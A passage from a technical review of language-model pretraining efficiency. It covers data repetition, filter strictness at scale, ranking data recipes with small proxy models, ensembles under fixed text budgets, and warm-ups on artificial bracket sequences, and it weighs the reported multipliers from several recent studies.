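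The same number of passes over repeated data can affect small and large models differently. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of passes rises slightly with model size when the number of tokens per parameter is held constant. A number chosen on a small model should therefore be slightly too low for a large one, which is safer than too high. Repeated text also became harmful after fewer passes when the learning rate began to decay earlier. The experiments repeated only one high-quality dataset per run, whereas a commercial mixture may repeat several.

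### Failures above the top step

Even a well-designed ladder ends far below the model it is meant to predict. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft trained its later model MAI-Base-2 for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. The run took about 14.6 million chip-hours. A test run with 1 percent of that compute would still take about 146,000 chip-hours, and developers would have to extrapolate its results to 100 times the compute.

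Some failures may occur only in models larger than those tested. In a large run, the loss can suddenly jump, and sometimes it doesn't recover. The numbers inside a model tend to grow with its width and depth unless the design prevents it, so a large model can exceed a limit that smaller ones never approach. A curve fitted to the smaller models' losses doesn't predict this, because losses below the limit look normal.

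Large runs also last longer, which gives rare failures more chances to occur. If a recipe fails on average once in a million steps, regardless of model size, a test of 10,000 steps has a 1 percent chance of showing the problem, while a run of 500,000 steps has a 39 percent chance. Repeating the short test with a few more seeds would raise the chance of seeing the failure only to a few percent.

Programming errors can also stay harmless until a model is large enough to take advantage of them. In some mixture-of-experts designs, the program decides which tokens an expert processes by comparing all the tokens in a text, including later ones. The choice therefore reveals a little about the words the model is supposed to predict. A small model may be unable to use this information, but a larger one may learn to. Its training loss will then look excellent while the text it writes gets worse, because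 the later words don't exist yet when it is writing.

Developers can reduce these risks by adding steps to the ladder and by tracking the sizes of weights, gradients and attention values as well as the loss. A quantity that grows or shrinks steadily from one step to the next can reveal a problem before it affects the loss. The problem with RMSNorm's ε would have shown up this way, because the numbers it normalizes shrink steadily as the model gets wider.

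### Abilities that small models lack

Ladders usually compare losses rather than test scores, which are often uninformative for the smaller models. In Hang and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the usual initialization scored 25.3 percent on MMLU, where guessing among the four answers gives 25 percent. Small initialization raised the MMLU score to 27.1 percent and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 2.7 to 7.6 percent. Much smaller models would probably have scored close to the minimum with either initialization, so a developer could not have seen the difference.

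Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted test scores against the models' losses on 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the scores followed a predictable trend. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much, or stayed flat and then jumped.

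Loss can also be misleading, depending on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did so when they measured it on program code.

Some of the irregular trends may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while a study with a wider range showed one. An ability can therefore look unaffected by scale when the models tested are too similar.

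## Data selection that helps small runs more than large ones

A data filter scores the documents in a large collection and keeps only the best. Strict filters work well in small experiments but tend to lose their advantage as runs get longer and models larger, mainly because they leave so little text that a long run has to repeat it. Some researchers also argue that large models have enough spare capacity to absorb poor text without harm, though the evidence for this is weaker.

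### How a filter runs out of text

Suppose a filter keeps 1 trillion tokens from a pool of 10 trillion. A test run of 100 billion tokens trains once on a tenth of the filtered data. A full run of 15 trillion tokens needs 15 passes over all of it. The table gives the number of passes for this filter, a looser one and no filter.

| Share of the pool kept | Text left | 100-billion-token run | 1-trillion-token run | 15-trillion-token run |
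|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 trillion | 0.1 | 1 | 15 |
| 30% | 3 trillion | 0.03 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 trillion | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The test run compares good text with average text when both are new to the model. In the full run, the model has already trained on most of the good text, while most of the average text is still new to it.

Suppose the filter has a token speedup of 2 on fresh text, at any run length. If 15 passes over the filtered collection teach the model as much as D_fresh tokens of new filtered text would, the speedup in the full run is roughly

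2 × D_fresh / 15 trillion

This calculation ignores the small loss from the half pass that the unfiltered run repeats. If the 15 passes are as useful as 7.5 trillion fresh tokens, the speedup is 1 and the filter makes no difference. If they are only as useful as 5 trillion, the speedup is 0.67 and the developer would do better without the filter.

Real collections can run short in the same way. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, point out that the best 10 percent of Nemotron-CC, a web collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, is only 630 billion tokens. Commercial models often train on more than 15 trillion, and training on 15 trillion would take about 24 passes over that subset.

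Developers can expose the problem in a small test by shrinking the data along with the run, as the Beam developers do.

### Quality against repetition

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, gave the first formal account of this trade-off. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and started from a common scaling law:

y = a · n^b + d

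Here y is the model's error, n is the number of training samples, and a, b and d are constants. A more negative exponent b means that the error falls faster, so Goyal and colleagues use b to measure the utility of the data. They assume that it shrinks with every repetition, so that on the k-th pass it is

b_k = b · (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions that halve the utility.

A pool of 128 million image-caption pairs was divided into tenths by quality, and a scaling law was fitted separately to each of the best four. The exponent was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than fresh samples from the fourth. A half-life of four repetitions would have this effect, since it would halve the best tenth's exponent to −0.09 by the fifth pass.

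For a mixture of equally large pools, they averaged the exponents and multiplied the half-life by the number of pools, which let them predict a mixture's results without training on it. The best choice in their main experiment was the top 10 percent of the pool for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20 percent for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that.

A comparison with unfiltered data showed the same pattern. In runs of 128 million samples, a widely used filter that keeps about 10 percent of the pool improved average accuracy by 7.5 percent. Beyond 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each sample about 35 times.

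These thresholds don't carry over to language models. CLIP compares each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Enlarging the pool may therefore delay the point where repetition becomes harmful. Goyal and colleagues also leave open whether their constants would hold for a pool 100 times as large.

### From strict filters to none

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) repeated well-filtered text until it matched the size of a more loosely filtered collection. At low compute, language models could get better results from the repeated text than from the looser collection. Heavy repetition raised the validation loss by a similar amount on all the datasets they tested.

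Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested data filtering at high compute. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, increasing model size and the number of passes over the data until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

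Mohri and colleagues compared the raw text of the smallest sample with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version. The loss was measured on cleaned web pages, educational pages and machine-written articles rather than on raw web text, which makes this a demanding test for the raw text.

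The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it may have done worse than raw text because it left too little to train on. Mohri and colleagues repeated that filter's runs with 100 million tokens, and raw text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

The larger the sample, the more passes a model needs before training on the raw text works better than training on filtered text. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on raw text did better than those trained on text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13 percent, after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these crossing points, Mohri and colleagues projected that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, raw text would become better than the RefinedWeb version at about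 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

The projection is very uncertain. Each run used one machine with eight H200 chips for at most two to three days, which allows no more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the projection extends more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Mohri and colleagues made it in two ways, fixing either the number of tokens per parameter or the number of passes over the data. The results agree, but both are based on the same crossing points. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

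### Spare capacity for poor text

Repetition can't explain all of these results, because model size mattered too. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw text seemed unlikely to overtake those trained on the output of four of the five filters, however long the run. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process poor text in parts of its network that barely affect how it handles good text, while a small model has to use the same parts for both.

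They illustrate this with a simple linear model that can store r independent patterns. Each kind of text has its own pattern, with a strength σ that depends partly on how common that text is. The best possible model stores the strongest patterns, and its avoidable error is the sum of the squared strengths of the rest:

error = σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

Suppose the training data contains three patterns, two from junk with squared strengths of 9 and 5, and one from useful text with a squared strength of 4. A model that can learn only the two strongest patterns learns only junk, so filtering out the junk helps it greatly. A model that can learn all three already learns the useful pattern, so the filter doesn't help it.

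Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the training text. One kind consisted of new web documents with their words in random order. Every amount they tried hurt the 15-million-parameter model. But after about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with the shuffled documents than without them. The only exception was the largest amount, eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, with which its loss was still higher at the end of the experiment. Shuffled documents still contain information about which words occur together, and a larger model can apparently use it. With strings of invented words, which contain no such information, the harm shrank as models grew.

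The experiments fit the spare-capacity explanation, but Mohri and colleagues present it as an after-the-fact explanation and did not look for separate parts inside the trained models. The runs also repeated their text many times, so the effect of capacity is hard to distinguish from that of repetition.

Mizrahi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only fresh text. They ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from standard tests and trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent. The top 3 percent worked best below about 10²¹ FLOP, and the top 10 percent at around 10²². They projected that the top 30 percent would be best beyond 10²³, although the runs behind the fit ended at 6 × 10²¹. The best share, in percent, followed

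F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. When they trained models of a fixed size on more and more text, the best share rose much more slowly. This suggests that the size of the model matters more than the length of the run, as the spare-capacity argument predicts.

If the formula held at larger scales, the best share would reach 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Mohri and colleagues projected a far higher figure, 10³⁰ FLOP, for raw web text. The figures differ partly because Nemotron-CC is already cleaned, so keeping all of it is a much smaller change than dropping every filter. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different formula might fit better as the share approaches 100 percent.

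Not every study finds this trend. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) used a quality classifier to filter data and varied the share kept, at several model sizes and run lengths. After allowing for noise, they saw no clear relation between compute and the best share to keep. They suspect that the trend in the other study comes from its extrapolation, but the results could also differ because the two filters select different documents.

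### Ranking data with small models

If the best filter depends on model size, small proxy models could rank data recipes in the wrong order. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using more than 20,000 training runs on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They built 23 recipes: ten mixtures of sources, three published web collections, six blends of higher- and lower-scoring pages, and four versions of one collection with different rules against repetitive text.

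They ranked the recipes by validation loss, once with small models and once with large ones. They tuned the large models separately for each recipe, as a developer would before an expensive run. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

At the usual learning rates of 0.0003 to 0.001 for the small models, the correlation between recipe rankings on the small and large models was below 0.75. When Wang and colleagues reduced the rate to less than 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. If recipe quality followed a normal distribution, about 22 percent of pairs of recipes would be in the wrong order at a correlation of 0.75, and about 12 percent at 0.92. At the usual rates, choosing the recipes that did best on the small models could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25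 compared with the best recipe.

Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate rather than from model size. For the same 125-million-parameter model, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of a web dataset and a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Each data recipe has its own best learning rate, so a shared rate can suit some datasets better than others, just as it can with optimizers.

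To explain why a very small rate helps, Wang and colleagues consider a single training step. It changes the validation loss by about

−η · g + (η²/2) · h

where η is the learning rate. The number g measures how well the gradient from the training text agrees with the gradient from the validation text, and h depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose recipe A has g = 1 and h = 100, while recipe B has g = 0.8 and h = 20. At a rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00095 and B by 0.00079. At 0.01, A lowers it by 0.005 and B by 0.007, so the order is reversed.

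At very small learning rates, the curvature term hardly matters. The ranking of recipes then depends on the agreement between gradients, which gives much the same order on small and large models. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for random-feature models. If the model is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide model. For language models, they recommend learning rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001.

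The method produces a ranking but not a multiplier, because a model that learns so slowly finishes far above its best loss. It also doesn't solve the problem of repetition, because all runs used fresh text. A strict filter could rank first on both the small and the large models and still be a poor choice for a run that has to train on the same text 15 times.

### How data changes the scaling law

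In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined which constants of the scaling law depend on the data. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering or deduplication and 9 by having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens of fresh text from these datasets, then fitted the usual scaling law to each dataset.

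All five constants (the limiting loss E, both coefficients and both exponents) changed, often with opposing effects on the loss. Removing offensive pages lowered the data coefficient B from 1,537 to 643, which reduces the loss, but also lowered the data exponent β from 0.23 to 0.18, which makes the loss fall more slowly in longer runs. Many of the fitted curves crossed, so the best dataset at one size was not the best at another.

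Training only on web pages rewritten as questions and answers lowered the fitted B from 4,202 to 1,586 and β from 0.321 to 0.291, compared with ordinary web text. Mixing the rewritten text with web pages raised β to about 0.34. The table shows the token speedups over web text that follow from the data term alone.

| Training text | 1 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
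| All questions and answers | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Two thirds questions and answers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| One third questions and answers | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The fully rewritten text looks best in the shortest run and worst in the longest. But the speedups for 10 trillion tokens are far outside the range of the experiments, and the exponents differ by only 0.02 to 0.03, about as much as the errors that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for a single exponent. The table also leaves out the changes in the model-size term and the compute used for rewriting. The 7-billion-parameter model that rewrote the text needs about 14 billion operations to generate a token, more than twice as many as it takes to train a 1-billion-parameter model on that token.

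The fits for filtered and deduplicated text are less reliable. For filters, B and β had a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation may reflect a real property of the data, or it may result from constants that compensate for each other, as in Volkova and colleagues' separate optimizer fits. Some fits gave values of E as low as 0.05, although text is far less predictable than that. Ardalani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the usual formula and test alternatives in an appendix.

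Even the direction of a change in β can depend on the fit. Removing exact duplicates lowers β from 0.171 to 0.156 in the paper's main comparison, but raises it from 0.195 to 0.209 in a separate table of exponents. The claimed compute savings are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, removing exact duplicates makes training 100 times as compute-efficient, and also removing near-duplicates multiplies that by another 10. That would be a 1,000-fold gain, but the paper gives the total as 300. The curves behind these figures extend to 10³⁵ FLOP.

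All the models also used a peak learning rate of 0.0003, whatever their size or dataset. Changing the learning rate easily reordered datasets in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so tuning it separately for each model might change some of the rankings here. The study gives good reason to expect data multipliers to vary with scale, but it doesn't establish how quickly any particular one rises or falls.

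### Which data gains last

The best evidence for a constant factor comes from choosing better documents without changing the amount of text. Mizrahi and colleagues compared their ranking with DCLM-Baseline, a widely used quality filter, with both keeping the top 10 percent. Their ranking had a compute multiplier of 1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on another, and its advantage persisted from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. At 6 × 10²² FLOP, it still scored 66.5 against 64.8 on the first pool.

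That advantage depends on what the developers want the model to do. The scores are averages over ten tests, and the ranking favoured documents similar to questions from those tests. On 39 other tests, the model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for the model trained on DCLM-Baseline. Even within the ten tests, the multiplier over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 on Winogrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

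In most of these studies, the gain from discarding more text varies with scale. Mizrahi and colleagues report an average multiplier of 4.7 over no filtering, but if the best share of text to keep rises to 100 percent, that multiplier must eventually fall to 1, and repeating the filtered text would make it fall sooner.

Removing duplicates may help large runs more than small ones. Suppose a document has one copy in the pool. If a random sample of 1 percent of the pool includes the document, there is only a 1 percent chance that it also includes the copy. A model trained on the whole pool sees both. Mohri and colleagues note that their samples probably contained far fewer duplicates than the full archive.

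Filters against false statements could also keep their value, because extra capacity doesn't help a model determine which of two contradictory claims is true. If enough documents name Copenhagen as the capital of France, even a large model will learn that. Such errors seem to be rare, at least in the four subjects that Mohri and colleagues checked, which included astronomy and medical genetics. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions and had a language model classify them. Documents that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as those that contradicted it.

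## Methods that claim to need several times less text

Strict filters leave developers with less text, and repeating that text helps only up to a point. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways for models to learn more from the same text, and they report much larger savings than any optimizer offers. Their claims range from a quarter less text to 900 times less. The largest claims come from comparisons that change several things at once, and others come from runs on too little text to be a good guide to commercial models.

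### Getting more from 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can become when the amount of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. In their main experiment, every model trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text. For the baseline, they used the usual remedies for scarce text, repeating it and enlarging the model, and tuned the learning rate and number of passes at each size. Both remedies soon stopped helping. After too many passes, the models overfitted, meaning they memorized the training text and became worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The baseline's best loss was about 3.75.

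Much stronger weight decay prevented most of the overfitting. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two larger sizes, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With these values, the smaller two models could make 16 passes over the text and the larger two 8, and the loss kept falling as models grew. It followed

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

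Ensembles, which combine several models with the same design and training text but different random seeds, lowered the loss further. For each possible next token, the program takes the geometric mean of the models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.5. The geometric means are 0.67 and 0.22, which add up to 0.89. Rescaling raises both, so the ensemble's loss is 0.11 lower than the average loss of its members, whichever token follows. This gain is larger when the members' predictions differ more. This may be why ensembles did best when each member trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which made the members overfit slightly.

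Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach 3.17. The table shows how much text the baseline would need to match each result.

| Recipe, trained on 200 million tokens | Text the baseline would need | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters | 418 million tokens | 2.09 |
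| One infinitely large model (fitted limit) | 458 million tokens | 2.29 |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 750 million tokens | 3.75 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models (fitted limit) | 1.03 billion tokens | 5.17 |

The multiplier of 5.17 is an extrapolation, not the result of a training run. For each of four model sizes, the researchers fitted a curve to the results of ensembles of up to five models. They then fitted another curve through the limits of those four curves. The best ensemble they trained has a multiplier of 3.75.

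### Whether the multiplier would last

Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found multipliers above 5 each time. But they trained baselines on at most 1.6 billion tokens. That is enough for the multiplier at 200 million tokens, where the baseline needs about 1 billion to catch up. At 400 million tokens, the baseline needs more than 2 billion, so the multipliers at 400 million and above depend on extrapolating the baseline results.

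The claim that the gain persists on larger collections rests on curves fitted to each recipe's results at the four amounts of text. The fitted exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the limiting losses were between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes had the same exponent and the same limiting loss, the multiplier would be constant. Kim and colleagues argue that the limiting losses should be equal, because with unlimited text and compute every good recipe's loss would approach the level set by the unpredictability of text itself. They call the analysis preliminary.

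Small differences between the fits would greatly change the result at 15 trillion tokens. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.75 at 200 million tokens, the new recipe has a loss of 3.17, and both have an exponent of 0.235. If the baseline's limit were 1.89 and the new recipe's 1.96, the new recipe would do worse at 15 trillion tokens. If the limits were swapped, its multiplier would be about 2,000. The experiments are compatible with a lasting fivefold gain, but four amounts of text that span a factor of 8 can't establish that the gain would last to 15 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 times the smallest amount tested.

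### What the saving costs

The ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train if each of its five large models made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies. The best baseline model on 200 million tokens had 600 million parameters and made four passes. The baseline needs 750 million tokens to match the ensemble, and four passes over that much text would take a model of the same size about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ensemble therefore has a data-efficiency multiplier of 3.75 but a compute multiplier of roughly 0.08, so a developer with enough text would be far better off with the baseline.

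Applying the same proportions to 15 trillion tokens would require five models with 105 trillion parameters each. Training them would take about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,500 times the estimate for Grok 4.

Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute with distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the output of a larger one. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the distilled model 3.36. The distilled model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit at one eighth of its size. Distillation even helped when the text came from a single model of the same size as the new one, which reached a loss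 of about 3.43. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the final model but adds to the compute needed for training, since developers have to train the models that generate the text first.

The best ensemble also scored 9 percent higher on average than the best model without strong weight decay on three tests of science and everyday knowledge.

Another experiment produced an even larger multiplier, but against a weaker baseline. Kim and colleagues continued training Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent, and the researchers report a 17.5-fold saving in text. But the single model used previously published settings, while the ensemble's members used smaller batches. On 4 billion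 tokens, smaller batches alone raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, so they might have improved the 73-billion-token run too. Kim and colleagues left the 17.5-fold figure out of the abstract of their 2026 conference version.

### Repetitions and larger tests

The basic result has held up in other experiments, though all of them used small collections. Q Labs, an AI company, runs a public contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, in which participants get 100 million tokens of web text and practically unlimited compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold saving in text a few weeks into the contest. An ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, matched what a standard model would achieve with 1 billion tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 100 million tokens would call for a model with 5 million parameters, and the ensemble has 3,600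 times as many. The contest uses only one amount of text, so it doesn't show whether the saving lasts with more.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues from Q Labs and several universities later studied how the settings should change with scale. They trained models with 30 to 398 million parameters on 25 to 400 million distinct tokens. With a fixed weight decay and no ensembles, the best loss on 100 million tokens was 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute made it worse. With adjusted settings and ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

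The best weight decay λ in these experiments was proportional to

N^0.398 · R^0.660 / U^0.870

where N is the number of parameters, R the number of passes and U the number of distinct tokens. Larger models and more passes need stronger weight decay, as Kim and colleagues had found. More distinct text reduces the need. With ten times as much text and the same model and number of passes, the best weight decay is only 13 percent of its previous value. The 30-fold increase is therefore specific to models that are very large for their text, and developers can't simply copy it into an ordinary run.

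The limits in Kim and colleagues' study rest on the assumption that well-tuned single models keep improving as they grow. A result from Baron and colleagues raises doubts about this. When they adjusted the settings but used only single models, the loss eventually rose again at high compute. They predicted the settings for these runs by formula instead of searching for them, so slightly wrong settings may have caused the rise. With ensembles, the loss kept falling throughout the range they tested.

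Baron and colleagues also estimated when a second ensemble member becomes a better use of compute than a larger model or more passes. This happens at about

C = 14,000 · U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For 1 trillion tokens, it would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the estimated compute of Grok 4. For 15 trillion, it would be about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 300 times that estimate. The last two figures are long extrapolations from collections of at most 400 million tokens. If they are roughly right, ensembles are of little use to a developer with 15 trillion tokens of good text but could soon become worthwhile in a field with much less text.

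The largest dataset in these follow-up studies had 3 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as Kim and colleagues used. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that batch size, which earlier studies had largely neglected, strongly affects the result. Rearranging the text into new sequences on every pass also helped. But the recipe that works best with unlimited compute can require an impractical number of training steps. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so a developer has to wait for the steps to run in order, however many chips are available.

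Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute required. *q0* (2026) replaces the separately trained members of an ensemble with snapshots from a single run, on the grounds that independent runs take too much compute for pretraining. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) recommends fewer passes for larger models when the text is fixed, which is consistent with the drop from 16 passes to 8 in Kim and colleagues' settings.

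### A warm-up on brackets

Pre-pretraining, a brief warm-up on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary training, saves less text but takes much less compute. In the best-known version, the symbols are many kinds of brackets, and every opening bracket has a matching closing one later in the sequence. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to keep track of earlier symbols. This is meant to teach the model to use earlier context without using up natural text.

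Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a warmed-up model with 1 billion parameters reached the baseline's loss with 33 percent fewer tokens of ordinary text, a token speedup of 1.5. They made only one such comparison at that size. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tested the method on six European languages, with two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), four kinds of bracket sequences and three random seeds. Each model trained on about 655 million tokens of ordinary text.

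For the smallest of their three model sizes, they report all 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket sequence. The warm-up reduced the number of tokens needed with all three seeds in 20 combinations, increased it with all three in 6, and had mixed results across seeds in the other 22. If each seed's result were a coin toss, about 6 combinations would show three gains and about 6 would show three losses. The 20 consistent gains suggest a real effect, although the combinations share baseline runs and so are not independent.

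The effect was most reliable in English, with consistent gains in 7 of 8 combinations, and depended strongly on the tokenizer. With the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3, 15 of 24 combinations gained consistently, but only 5 did with the one from Google's Gemma 3. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the same warm-up became a different sequence of tokens. Larger models gave mixed results. All the models were trained on fewer than 3 tokens per parameter, so the study can't show what happens in a run of normal length.

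### The same saving at 15 trillion tokens

The largest test so far, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026), covers models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The warm-up on brackets lasted 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. In runs of 21 billion tokens, the warm-up raised the average score on ten tests by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. A warm-up on the same amount of ordinary text had almost no effect, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

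The researchers then extended the training of the 3-billion-parameter models to 100 billion tokens. On one data mixture, the warmed-up model averaged 62.3 percent after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline averaged 62.0 percent after 84 billion. They conclude that the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens.

The effect on a run of 15 trillion tokens depends on how the saving grows. If it stays at 21 billion tokens, the token speedup is about 1.001, too small to notice. If it grows in proportion to the run, the speedup is 84/63, or 1.33, and the saving is 3.75 trillion tokens. Measuring the 21 billion tokens against the full 100-billion-token run gives a more cautious speedup of about 1.27.

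Within the tested range, the results fit a proportional saving better than a fixed one. If the saving were fixed at 21 billion tokens, a warmed-up model trained on 21 billion tokens would match a baseline trained on 42 billion, but one trained on 100 billion would match a baseline trained on only 121 billion. The warmed-up model's lead in test scores should therefore have shrunk considerably. Instead, its lead on this mixture was 1.1 points at 21 billion tokens and 1.2 at 100 billion, reaching up to 1.6 in between. On a second mixture, the lead grew from 1.2 to 1.6.

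These figures are too noisy to give a precise multiplier. The researchers compared the long runs only about every 21 billion tokens. The claimed saving is based on a difference of 0.3 points between the warmed-up model at 63 billion tokens and the baseline at 84 billion. By comparison, the warmed-up model's lead at equal token counts rose by 0.5 points between the first two checkpoints. At the end of one long run, a warmed-up model was 15.5 points behind the baseline on the grammar test, though its average on the ten other tests was higher. At 7 billion parameters, the average lead was only 0.6 points. That run stopped at 75.5 billion tokens, about 11 per parameter compared with 33 for the smaller model, so it is unclear whether the lead was smaller because of model size or the shorter training.

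The gain also depended on the ordinary text that followed. One of the four data mixtures gave no gain at 3 billion parameters, and the researchers could not explain why. Removing all web text from another mixture reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2.

The paper attributes the benefit to better retrieval of information from earlier in a text. Three kinds of artificial sequence that require the model to find a particular earlier position helped. A fourth, which only requires the model to know whether a symbol has appeared before, lowered the average score by 7.2 points.

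### Pre-pretraining against a better baseline

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They first repeated an earlier experiment on a model with 400 million parameters and about 9 billion tokens of ordinary text. The warm-up used cellular automata, grids of symbols that change step by step according to a fixed rule. It lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 5.4 percent, which is a token speedup of about 1.4 by the 2022 constants.

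They then reduced the standard deviation of the embedding table's initial random values from 1 to 0.02. This lowered the baseline's perplexity by 9.0 percent, more than the warm-up had. With the new initial values, the warm-up no longer made a measurable difference. The researchers did not retune the warm-up's length, but the original baseline had clearly been too weak.

In their other experiments, they tuned the settings and used a better initialization throughout. Adding the warm-up to a fixed amount of ordinary text helped with 50 million and 100 million tokens but not with 1 billion, as expected if the saving is fixed. When the warm-up had to share a fixed compute budget with ordinary training, it never lowered the loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, using the compute for more passes over that text worked better than using it for artificial sequences. In the largest comparison,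 with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, the warm-up improved neither the loss nor the average score on 22 tests.

The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial sequences. Stern and colleagues measured the loss on those sequences throughout training, and it rose as soon as training on ordinary text began. Mixing 5 percent artificial sequences into every batch prevented this but didn't significantly improve the loss on ordinary text.

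The two large studies don't directly contradict each other. The September study claims higher test scores rather than a lower loss, and its gains are clearest at 3 billion parameters, more than three times the size of Stern and colleagues' largest model. Better retrieval of earlier information could raise some scores without visibly changing the average loss. But Stern and colleagues point out that the September study kept the initialization fixed, so its baseline may be weak in the same way as the one they corrected. It is unclear whether the gain at 3 billion parameters would survive a better initialization.

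### Small models with very large multipliers

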